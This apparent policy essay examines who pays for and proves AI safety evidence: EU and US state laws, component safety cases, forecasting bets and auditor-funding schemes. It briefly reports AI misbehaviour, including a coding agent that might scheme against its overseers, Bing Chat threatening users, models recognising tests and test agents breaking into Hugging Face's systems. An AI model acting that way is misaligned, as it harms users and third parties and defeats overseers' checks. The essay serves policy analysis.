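The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that could pose "systemic risks", which by default means models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to write a risk management framework and to test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. They also send the European AI Office a report on each model that explains why the remaining risks are acceptable, using criteria the developers set themselves.

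The Code also affects who pays outside evaluators. Developers normally have to use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they can't find anyone qualified. They also agree to give some evaluators free access to their models after release. METR and others have so far relied on developers' goodwill for such in-kind support, but the Code now requires some of it.

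California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to hire any. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Vague claims are harder to prove false, so developers could respond by wording their claims more cautiously but no more precisely.

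New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, closely follows California's law after amendments. It also requires large developers to publish a safety framework. They must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, where California normally allows 15 days, and a new office within New York's financial regulator will oversee them.

Developers therefore pay to write these documents and to run their own tests, but the burden of proof has only partly shifted to them. An AI developer can release a model once it considers its own evidence good enough, leaving the regulator to find any fault afterwards, whereas an oil operator with a weak safety case has to wait. Neither the Code nor SB 53 has an hourly charge like HSE's, so a developer doesn't pay more for submitting a report that is hard to follow.

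### Customers who have to make their own case

Most organisations that use frontier models didn't build them, and some have to make their own safety claims. A company that puts an AI model into a medical device or a factory has to show that the whole product is safe. EU law requires developers to tell such customers about a model's capabilities and limits, but that information falls well short of a safety argument.

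Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, acted out what this means for a customer. They invented RobotCorp, a company whose robots work next to people in places such as car factories. Its chief executive wanted to speed up software development with a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5. For 12 weeks, members of a small team played the experts who had to justify the plan and the executive who had to approve it. They chose Gemini 2.5 because Google DeepMind had published a safety case on whether the model could scheme, meaning secretly work against the people in charge of it.

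The team hoped to use Google DeepMind's document as a component safety case, an argument about one part that the builder of a larger system can incorporate into its own case, but the document didn't fit. Google DeepMind had argued that scheming couldn't cause severe harm when Google used the model internally. That argument relied partly on Google's own oversight, and RobotCorp would be buying the model without the people and systems that oversaw it at Google. Google DeepMind also defined "severe harm" as damage above $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. Finally, the case had flaws that neither Google DeepMind nor later reviewers had resolved.

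RobotCorp had to start building its own case. The team limited the plan to product developers, then added monitoring of the agent's code and changes to the robots that would reduce the damage if harmful code got through. They listed 18 ways the argument could still fail, including that the agent might do harm faster than its overseers could respond. The team could not yet justify using the agent, so by the end the executive was deciding whether to invest in better controls and more evidence.

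A role-play with a fictional company is limited evidence of what real customers experience. The team had no working controls to test, and one member had led an earlier critical review of Google DeepMind's case. But the main problem doesn't depend on the role-play. A robot maker can't tell from a claim about Google's internal use of a model whether that model is safe in the robot maker's own factory software.

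Barrett and colleagues propose that developers ship frontier models with component safety cases. Each would state the conditions under which its claims hold and what the customer must do to maintain those conditions. It would also describe the model's known failure modes and how someone might attack it, and report capability test results for a specific version of the model, so that the customer knows when the results no longer apply. Suppliers of safety-critical parts for cars, railways and industrial equipment already provide similar documents. EU chemicals law likewise requires manufacturers to supply safety data for their products.

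Under the proposal, a developer could test the model once and thousands of customers could use the results, which would save a lot of repeated work. Customers would still have to pay part of the cost. Barrett and colleagues expect that developers will soon be unable to argue that their most capable models are too weak to do harm, and they know of no component case showing that a model is safe in every setting because its goals are sound. Developers would then have to rely on arguments about controls, many of which only the customer can install. If developers are responsible for what they know about a model, then by the same reasoning customers are responsible for what they know about its surroundings. For example, Google could pay to find out how often its agent writes dangerous code, but RobotCorp would have to pay to show that its robots stop before they hit someone.

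## The case for making those who warn of danger pay

People who warn about AI make claims too, and some want governments to act on them. A rule that holds back a model deprives its developer of revenue and everyone else of the model's benefits. Many people therefore think whoever asks for such a rule should first say exactly what harm they expect and show evidence for it. Otherwise anyone could impose large losses on others by describing a frightening possibility, and developers would have to spend money disproving it.

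Individuals make a similar demand of each other. If someone is sure that disaster is coming, a skeptic may ask them to name something that will happen before it and bet on that. Accepting the bet means doing some hours of work and risking a public loss, whereas in policy the critic has to produce evidence.

### Who has to justify a restriction

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue on grounds of political legitimacy that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government wants to stop developers from releasing models that anyone can download, it has to explain why to the people who would lose out. A probability alone is not an explanation. If they announced an 80 percent chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would act on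 it without asking for their evidence.

They find no good evidence behind estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but nothing like extinction from AI has happened before. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have a physical theory and thousands of small impacts to extrapolate from, but there is no equivalent theory for AI. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgment, which varies widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional forecasting record, gave 0.38 percent. The estimate of a fairly worried AI expert (at the 75th percentile) was at least 100 times that of a fairly relaxed superforecaster (at the 25th).

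Track records are little help in choosing between them. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who gives the same probabilities but never goes below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the 1 percent floor affects only one question in a hundred, and even there it lowers the second forecaster's score very little. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts from each to be 95 percent confident that the better one would be ahead.

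That figure assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, so their luck differs too. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough with the other assumptions unchanged, or about 1,000 if every question concerned an event with less than a 1 percent chance. But nobody has a thousand settled questions about rare AI disasters, and skill at forecasting other rare events might not carry over to them.

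Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. They explicitly place the burden of proof on advocates of restriction, who rely on high estimates of the risk and so have to defend them, including against the suspicion that people who already worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting it.

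The essay also says that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader replied that uncertainty about the risk undermines this claim too, which seems right. If nobody can estimate the risk well enough to justify a restriction, nobody can know that a restriction would increase it. This reply doesn't affect the argument from legitimacy, which is about who has to justify using force. But that argument treats releasing a model as the neutral option. People who never agreed to bear the risk could also say that a developer is imposing it on them because of a controversial belief that the model is safe.

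### What counts as evidence

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), whose seventeen authors include Narayanan, makes a narrower demand. It says that evidence for the risks behind "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard. It calls for researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. Active Site's biology trial measured this, but a critic who had to run such a trial before anyone would listen would need $1.9 million and the help of several developers.

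Bommasani and colleagues want policymakers, not critics, to fund research on the risks in universities, civil society, government and industry. They also favor transparency requirements for advanced models and an early warning system that combines laboratory tests with reports of real harm. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, Bommasani explains that policy can speed up the production of evidence, so that a lack of it doesn't paralyze policymakers. Under this approach, critics carry the burden of proof for strict rules, while taxpayers pay for research and developers pay to disclose what they know.

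The group also proposes a blueprint that matches possible findings to policy responses in advance. People who disagree about how likely a finding is could still agree on what to do if it occurs. This would make it easier for critics to be precise, because they could name the finding that worries them without having to prove that it will occur.

Politicians and lobbyists have used the same language more bluntly. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have put safety duties on developers of the largest models. The newsletter Transformer reported a sudden increase in calls for "evidence-based policy", many of them from critics of the bill who doubted that AI would ever pose catastrophic risks. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Newsom vetoed the bill,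 saying California's approach had to be based on "empirical evidence and science".

If only observed harm counts as evidence, nobody can ever justify preventing a new kind of catastrophe, because there would be no evidence until it happened. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses a broader definition of evidence that includes predictions, simulations, comparisons with past cases and tests in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Under that definition, people who warn of danger could meet the burden of proof, at least in principle.

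### Rules that produce evidence

Even with a broad definition, a high standard of evidence can stop people from gathering the evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, give the example of Bing Chat, Microsoft's AI search assistant, which threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on its cause. Outsiders who wanted to warn about similar failures in more powerful systems had to do so without the best evidence.

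Casper and colleagues also point out that a system can look safe until the day it fails. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth. By the usual statistical bound, nine successes rule out only a failure rate above roughly 30 percent, so a critic could doubt the shuttle's safety without having to explain those successes.

Their solution depends on the kind of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, while process rules govern how they go about it. For food, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, and requiring a label with nutrition facts is a process rule. Thin evidence may be a good reason to postpone the ban, but it is also a good reason to require the label, since the label produces information.

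Casper and colleagues list 15 measures of this kind for AI. For example, governments could require developers to register their most advanced systems, commission outside risk assessments and report serious incidents. In February 2025 Britain and the United States each had only one fully in place, a government institute that studies AI. California and New York have since introduced several of the others for large developers.

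Process rules cost less than bans, but outside assessments can still be expensive. Casper and colleagues reply that the leading developers have already promised to do the most burdensome things on the list. To the worry that paperwork will lead to stricter rules later, they answer that this would happen because the information persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of evidence-based policy. This is a good answer if the information is clear, but it leaves open what a government should do if experts still disagree once the documents arrive.

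The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait.

The dilemma is worse for some risks than for others. Criminals already use AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, so it is reasonable to ask someone who wants a rule against these to bring examples. It is harder to bring examples of AI helping someone make a biological weapon. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a beginner make such a weapon. The developers treated their own uncertainty as a reason to act, so critics didn't have to prove the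 danger first.

A government that waits for conclusive tests before deciding could end up with worse evidence than it has now. Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become less reliable because models more often recognize that they are in a test.

### Stating how much nobody knows

Critics could be more precise about their ignorance without running any experiments. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, of which one has a star and two are blank. The evidence for rolling a star is 1/6, the evidence against it is 2/6, and the remaining 3/6 is ignorance. If asked for a probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you saw has a star, but that answer leaves out that you haven't seen half of the die.

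An estimate of AI risk can hide how much the expert doesn't know. An expert who gives a 25 percent chance of catastrophe might think the evidence is 25 percent for it and 75 percent against. But another expert could give the same number while seeing 0.1 percent for, 0.3 percent against and 99.6 percent ignorance, since 0.1 is a quarter of the 0.4 percent that isn't ignorance.

How a government treats the 99.6 percent left to ignorance depends on who carries the burden of proof. If critics carry it, they can count only the 0.1 percent supported by evidence of danger, whereas developers would have to address the 99.7 percent that the evidence hasn't ruled out. Two officials could therefore accept everything the second expert says and reach opposite decisions. Lohn suggests that policymakers ask for the strength of the evidence on each side as well as a probability. Answering would take a critic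 a few minutes and would show whether a warning rests on evidence of danger or on a lack of evidence of safety.

### The tobacco precedent

Demands for more proof have a bad reputation, largely because they were used to delay regulation of cigarettes. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, head of research at British American Tobacco in the 1960s and 1970s, helped organize the company's campaign to delay regulation. He later broke with the company and wrote that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues quote both men and see the same tactics in the debates over acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, where companies promoted slanted research and then complained that the science was unsettled.

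Some of this applies to AI. Developers hold much of the evidence about their models, and they employ or fund many of the people who study them. Casper and colleagues say that five of the seventeen signatories of the 2024 statement on evidence-based policy, including a vice president at Meta, had undisclosed company ties. In October 2024, a note was added to the statement saying that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but it didn't name them. The signatories may have believed what they signed, but readers should have been told who might gain from a delay.

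The comparison with tobacco is weaker on the evidence. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, and researchers could count deaths among smokers and nonsmokers. People who asked for more proof were asking Congress to disregard proof it had. Nobody has a similar record of AI catastrophes, so someone who says the evidence is thin may be right. AI developers have also published some evidence against their own interests, as when they reported that they could not rule out their models helping beginners with weapons.

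The choice of examples is also a problem, because the warnings about tobacco, acid rain and the ozone layer all proved correct. Some warnings about new technologies have proved wrong, and anyone who asked for proof in those cases did the public a favor. Casper and colleagues print the 1965 testimony next to Lofgren's letter and a 1990 article against action on climate change, with the subjects removed, and invite readers to guess which is which. Guessing is hard, but it would be just as hard if one of the three dangers were imaginary.

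The precedent gives a good reason not to let a company win because its critics lack evidence that it withheld. When a party to a lawsuit destroys documents, a court may assume that they would have hurt that party's case. A regulator could similarly assume that test results a developer refuses to share would hurt the developer's case. Critics would still have to say what they were worried about, but they would no longer lose for lack of evidence that only the developer could supply.

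### Christiano's offer to bet

In November 2021, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano tried to get a precise prediction from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. Both thought AI was dangerous, but Christiano expected it to transform the economy in fairly smooth steps first, while Yudkowsky thought life might look normal until shortly before the catastrophe.

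Christiano offered to bet on anything to do with AI, science or technology, and let Yudkowsky pick the question. He reasoned that because their views of the future were so different, they should also make different predictions about the next few years. He suggested several topics, such as how often trends break and which industries would earn the profits from AI. He said it was then up to Yudkowsky to respond.

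Yudkowsky didn't think he owed anyone a prediction. He held that the end point of a process can be easier to predict than the path to it. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster, for example, can be sure of losing without being able to predict a single move. In the short run, he said, he and Christiano would extrapolate the same trends. When he said that something drastic could start in a particular year, he was mostly admitting ignorance. If Christiano found the future more predictable than that, Yudkowsky said, Christiano could publish his own forecast for the next five years and take the credit.

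Christiano answered that forecasts from only one side wouldn't show whose view deserved more trust. He proposed a batch of small disagreements about surprising events. Suppose Yudkowsky gave each of five events a 20 percent chance and Christiano gave each 5 percent. If none of them happened, Christiano would lead by 5 × log₂(0.95/0.80), or about 1.2 bits. If exactly one happened, Yudkowsky would lead by about one bit. This partly answers Yudkowsky's point about paths, because someone who expects more surprises can win without knowing which one will happen.

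Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually found one question on which they clearly disagreed, which was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16 percent or more. Christiano started lower and went up to 8 percent after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. They staked "epistemic credit" rather than money, as *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records. Yudkowsky would gain one bit if an AI won gold, since log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1, and Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit if none did.

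In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model earned 35 of 42 points on that year's problems, enough for gold, according to the announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. Google also reached gold. A commenter on Christiano's post later reported that a prediction market on the question had resolved to yes, with Christiano's confirmation, which meant Yudkowsky had won.

Yudkowsky beat Christiano only modestly, because Yudkowsky had also thought a gold medal unlikely. A commenter who wrote down 30 percent in advance beat Yudkowsky by about 0.9 bits, almost as much as Yudkowsky's margin over Christiano.

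Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal, which would lose him the bet, might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 percent, and of a very sudden takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. Those are large changes to base on a school contest. But he had also warned that the bet would provide little evidence about deeper disagreements, such as whether progress is smooth in fields where companies invest heavily. By the time the bet was settled, one reader had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

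### Good reasons to stay imprecise

The first burden of making a claim checkable is the work of agreeing on a test. Yudkowsky said he and Christiano had spent a fair amount of time looking for points on which they would disagree before the world started to end, and Christiano wondered whether betting was a good use of time. Even then, they had not settled whether the AI had to exist before the 2025 contest or only by the end of the year, as Christiano explained in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?* The omission turned out not to matter, but it could easily have started a new argument.

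A skeptic needs only one sentence to demand a precise prediction, but answering may take hours. A well-known critic who accepted every such challenge would have little time for anything else. Skeptics can also apply the demand selectively. One participant in discussions of Yudkowsky's record complained that a forecaster had dismissed Yudkowsky's loosely worded successes as impossible to score, then welcomed an equally loose list of his failures.

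Making a claim precise can also mean replacing the important question with an easier one. Christiano was more confident that AI would fail at the hardest olympiad problems than that it would miss gold, because a lucky set of easy problems could be enough for a medal. But "hardest" was difficult to define. He chose problem 6, with exceptions depending on the branches of mathematics involved, and a commenter pointed out that this could still be a problem that a machine could prove in one line.

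The AI systems won gold at the 2025 IMO by solving five problems and missing the one hard problem. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* found that the five were of easy to medium difficulty and didn't require new capabilities. So Christiano lost the bet, but that year's problems barely tested the belief he held most firmly.

Large forecasting sites have the same difficulty. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96 percent chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. The question defined this as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought the definition was too weak to mean much for policy.

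Finally, nobody can collect on a bet that the world will end. Yudkowsky thought Christiano's view made it more likely that the world economy would double within four years before any catastrophe. Christiano was happy to bet on that, but he noted that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world ended, and would then be paid just before it did. The skeptic could instead pay at the start and get back a larger sum if the world survived. The pessimist could then spend the money in time, but the skeptic would have to trust someone who expects no future to save for the repayment. Refusing to bet on extinction is therefore weak evidence about whether someone sincerely expects it.

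Tetlock criticizes forecasters who avoid precision, because vague wording means they can never be proved wrong. A forecaster risks nothing by warning that AI "could" escape human control, and will look wise if it does. Neither the forecaster nor anyone else can learn from a record of such warnings.

I find Tetlock's reply convincing about the reasons for a warning, even where the warning itself has to stay vague.

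## The case for public money or an industry levy

Critics rarely have the money to test the models they warn about, and developers have little reason to pay for evidence that could count against their products. Some people therefore want taxpayers, or the AI industry as a whole, to pay for outside checks.

Once someone has produced sound evidence about a risk, everybody can use it. Active Site's biology trial cost $1.9 million, and developers and governments that contributed nothing can read the results as easily as the funders can. Suppose that five developers would each gain $1 million from such a trial. Together they would gain $5 million, but none of them would pay $1.9 million alone, and each would rather let the other four pay. Economists call such evidence a public good, and the usual way to fund one is to make everyone who benefits contribute. The people whom a dangerous model might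 harm would benefit too, and taxes are probably the only practical way for them to pay together.

This reasoning works best for general questions, such as whether current models help beginners make a virus. A developer that can't release a model without evidence about that particular model already has a reason to buy it, as oil operators do. For that evidence, the better argument is that a company shouldn't choose its own checker. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books, and ignored signs of fraud. One scandal is weak evidence about auditors in general, though an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat also supports this argument.

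Even with pooled money, a company could still pick a lenient checker, and a regulator could pick the checker while the company pays. Any scheme therefore has to decide who pays, who picks the checker, who sets the standard and who guarantees access to the model.

### Government evaluators

The simplest scheme is for a government to hire evaluators and pay them from taxes, as Britain does at its AI Security Institute. Developers then have no fee to withhold, but they can still refuse access to their models. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, the policy researchers Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, two of them former AI officials at US agencies, write that companies now grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time, and under a non-disclosure agreement. A government can spend tens of millions a year on evaluators and still depend on a developer's goodwill to see a model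 before its release.

The EU's AI Act gives public evaluators more power. It creates a scientific panel of experts who must be independent of AI developers. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Europe appointed 60 of them in June 2026. The panel advises the European AI Office and can formally alert it to a model that seems to pose a concrete risk across the EU. The European Commission can then evaluate the model, appoint independent experts to help, and fine a developer that refuses access. But 60 advisers can't run every test, and the AI Office also relies on contractors such as METR.

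A draft bill in the US Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly stations resident inspectors at nuclear plants. On-site evaluators could examine models that a company uses only internally and talk to the people who trained them, the kind of access that the Cambridge auditor Maurice Chiodo values most. The bill is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

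Publicly funded evaluators don't depend on developers for money, but they do depend on the government. A government may need the product it is judging, as Britain's did with the Nimrod aircraft. Governments now buy AI models for their agencies and want domestic companies to stay ahead of foreign rivals, so a minister might not welcome a finding that delays a domestic model. A legislature can also cut an evaluator's budget after an unpopular report.

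### A fund that hires the assessors

Koivula and Tlaie want the industry to pay without letting any company hire its own assessor. Their model is TÜV, the German system of inspection bodies that now certifies cars and medical devices. In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery and killed one person. A qualified technician could have spotted the fault, but regular inspections weren't yet common. More than 20 entrepreneurs responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers.

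For AI, the leading developers would pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In July 2025, when they proposed this, the top companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would owe between $9.5 million and $50 million. Koivula and Tlaie note that this is roughly what large American companies pay their financial auditors. The smallest contribution would buy five trials like Active Site's every year, and the largest about 26.

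The contributions would grow automatically with the industry, which is an advantage over grants that donors must renew. But somebody would have to define which spending counts. A data center may be used both to train models and to serve ordinary cloud customers, and a developer that rents its computing would have little capital spending to report. Unless the formula included rent, two developers with equally powerful models could owe very different amounts.

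An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Koivula and Tlaie think this would ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling their money. The fund would require assessors to have good security and a record of finding weaknesses in AI systems. It would move them to a different developer after a set period, much as Britain makes listed companies change their auditors. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting attempts to interfere with their work.

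The fund could replace some of the in-kind support that evaluators now accept. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR investigated. Stan reports that METR used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI for the investigation and ran it with a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. The smallest contribution to the fund would be more than 20 times the value of those credits. But the fund couldn't buy access to an unreleased model, because it would have no power to demand that access.

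The proposal also depends on companies agreeing to join. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that helped pay for the biology trial, to bring together the founding members and provide the initial funding. A developer that stayed out would save up to $50 million a year and still benefit from any trust in AI that the others paid for. The boiler owners had a stronger reason to volunteer, because an explosion would wreck their own premises. If someone misuses an AI model to make a weapon, most of the damage falls on people unconnected to the developer. To become a true levy, the fund would probably need a law requiring developers to pay.

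### A regulator that the industry pays for

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI in which participation would eventually be compulsory. The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). American brokerage firms fund FINRA, which oversees them under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Three days after Hassabis's proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan.

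Under the scheme Nguyen and colleagues describe, developers would submit a model up to 30 days before its release, and the body would test it for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Participation would be voluntary at first, but once the process had been shown to work, no company could deploy a frontier model in the United States without going through it.

Thirty days is enough time to run benchmarks and have experts attack a model's safeguards. It's too short for a trial like Active Site's, whose 39 sessions would take nearly eight weeks even at five a week. Oil operators normally submit their safety cases at least six months in advance. A body with a 30-day limit would have to do its slower research between releases and assume that the results still applied to the next model.

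Nguyen and colleagues worry more about industry funding than about the choice of institution. They compare it to the funding of credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to protect itself from industry influence by having more public members than industry members on its board. Critics still worry about "composition drift", in which the public members acquire their own conflicts of interest and the board gradually moves away from public priorities.

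Nguyen and colleagues propose dividing the work into three parts and funding each differently. Only neutral money, none of it from AI companies, would pay for the specifications that define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Developers would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering body that maintains AI benchmarks. Institutions with a record of serving the public interest would do the evaluations. The suggested pairing is the research organisation RAND, which has experience with classified work, and a civil rights group such as the Center for Democracy and Technology.

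Keeping developers' money away from the definitions makes sense, because a definition can decide the result, as it could with Amodei's forecast about code. But testing tools contain definitions too, since whoever builds a benchmark chooses the tasks and the passing score. The people who write the specifications would therefore have to review the tools, and taxpayers or foundations would have to pay for enough experts to do it.

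Nguyen and colleagues also want each developer to sign a multiyear agreement covering both money and access to its models, including those it uses only internally, so that it couldn't quietly withdraw either one. This may be the most useful part of their plan, since evaluators can replace a developer's money more easily than its models.

Nguyen and colleagues expect that a central body with early access to every leading company's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Some of its findings would be national security secrets, such as a working method for attacking a power grid. Nguyen and colleagues propose publishing a rating, giving the developer the detailed findings, and classifying only the details of dangerous capabilities. Outsiders would then have to trust the rating without seeing the evidence, as they already do when Anthropic redacts a METR report.

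### Private checkers with state approval

California has chosen to approve private checkers and let developers hire them. Governor Newsom signed two laws on September 9, 2026 (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). SB 813 requires a state agency to decide by January 2028 how private bodies can qualify as "independent verification organizations". AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit an AI system for compliance with state law (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). Auditors will pay an annual fee to register, and CalMatters says people will be able to report auditors for misconduct.

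SB 813 (text in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) lets a checker take payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates". The payment can't depend on the result, which rules out a bonus for a favorable report, but the developer still chooses among the approved checkers and can hire a more lenient one next year. Each checker will have to report changes in its funding that affect its independence, so the state might notice one that depends on a single client.

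Earlier versions of the bill would have given the state a larger role. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes plans for a state commission on AI safety, funded by fees on the checkers. The Business Software Alliance (2026), the software industry's trade association, welcomed August amendments that removed both the commission and a requirement for the state to write minimum safety standards. Under the final law, checkers propose their own benchmarks and methods when they apply. The agency judges the applications against criteria it develops with advice from working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

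The final law doesn't require anyone to hire a checker. The original bill gave developers a strong reason to hire one by offering them civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The final law drops the immunity but still makes an audit relevant, though not decisive, in a lawsuit. The Business Software Alliance still opposed the bill, partly because it thought this provision would push companies to buy audits defensively.

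Illinois has created the demand that California's law lacks. In July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed a law that requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, StateScoop reports. The law also has rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on the bill. A developer could meet the Illinois requirement by hiring a checker that California has approved. It could no longer go without a checker, but it would still choose and pay its own.

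Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The revised bill contains no binding federal safety standards, according to Transformer. Much would therefore depend on the judgment of whoever interprets the evaluations. The bill wouldn't override stronger state laws, so developers could face a federal evaluation as well as an audit in Illinois.

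### The White House accord

The Trump administration prefers that companies police themselves. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It recommends that developers build internal controls that track a model's abilities and alignment, make a dedicated team responsible for them, appoint an external auditor to verify that the controls work, and form an independent board committee to review the auditor's reports (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*).

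The accord originally had no dates. On December 3 the companies agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also aim to have the board committees meet by January 31, 2027, to review compliance.

The deadline makes part of the promise checkable, since anyone should be able to find out by New Year's Day whether each company has signed a contract with an auditor. But Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or keep the largest risks out of the audit's scope. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these terms undefined.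 Without them, someone could read every contract and still not know whether the companies had kept their word.

There is no deadline for finishing an audit (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The government also announced no way to enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The developers will choose and pay the auditors, decide what they may see, and meet regularly to write the standards. Supporters of public money or a levy would change all of these features. Still, six large companies will each need an auditor within a month, and that demand could bring new firms into the field faster than a law that takes effect in 2028.

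### Four levels of assurance

Audits can differ so much that a reader learns very little from the word "audit" alone. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. Its many contributors include staff of METR and other organisations that do this kind of work.

Level 1 matches the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly assess the properties of a particular system. At level 2, they see more non-public information, take fewer of the company's statements on trust and examine how the whole company manages risk. At levels 3 and 4, they would take still less on trust, and at level 4 they could rule out any significant deception by the company. The paper recommends level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 soon for the most advanced developers. Nobody yet has the technology or the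 organisation to carry out audits at levels 3 and 4.

Changing who pays the auditor can achieve little on its own. An auditor with a guaranteed public salary who works at level 1 still depends on what the company says about itself, and may never find out if the company leaves out an unfavorable test. More money could pay for the research needed to make the higher levels possible, and the paper recommends that philanthropists, governments and developers fund it.

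The levels would also be an easy way to improve the accord. If each company had promised a level 2 audit with a published report by a fixed date, outsiders could compare the six results. The paper also recommends an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw a careless auditor's accreditation. This body would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal and funds through a compulsory fee on public companies and brokers.

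### Comparing the designs

The designs differ most in who picks the checker and who guarantees access.

| Design | Who pays | Who picks the checker | Who sets the standard | Who guarantees access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | Government | The institute, for its own tests | Nobody; developers agree to it |
| EU scientific panel | Taxpayers | European Commission | EU law and the Code of Practice | EU law, with fines |
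| SAFE AI Act draft | Probably taxpayers | Government | Probably a new federal regulator | Federal law |
| Koivula and Tlaie's fund | Developers, with some donors | The fund | The fund, with outside advice | Nobody yet |
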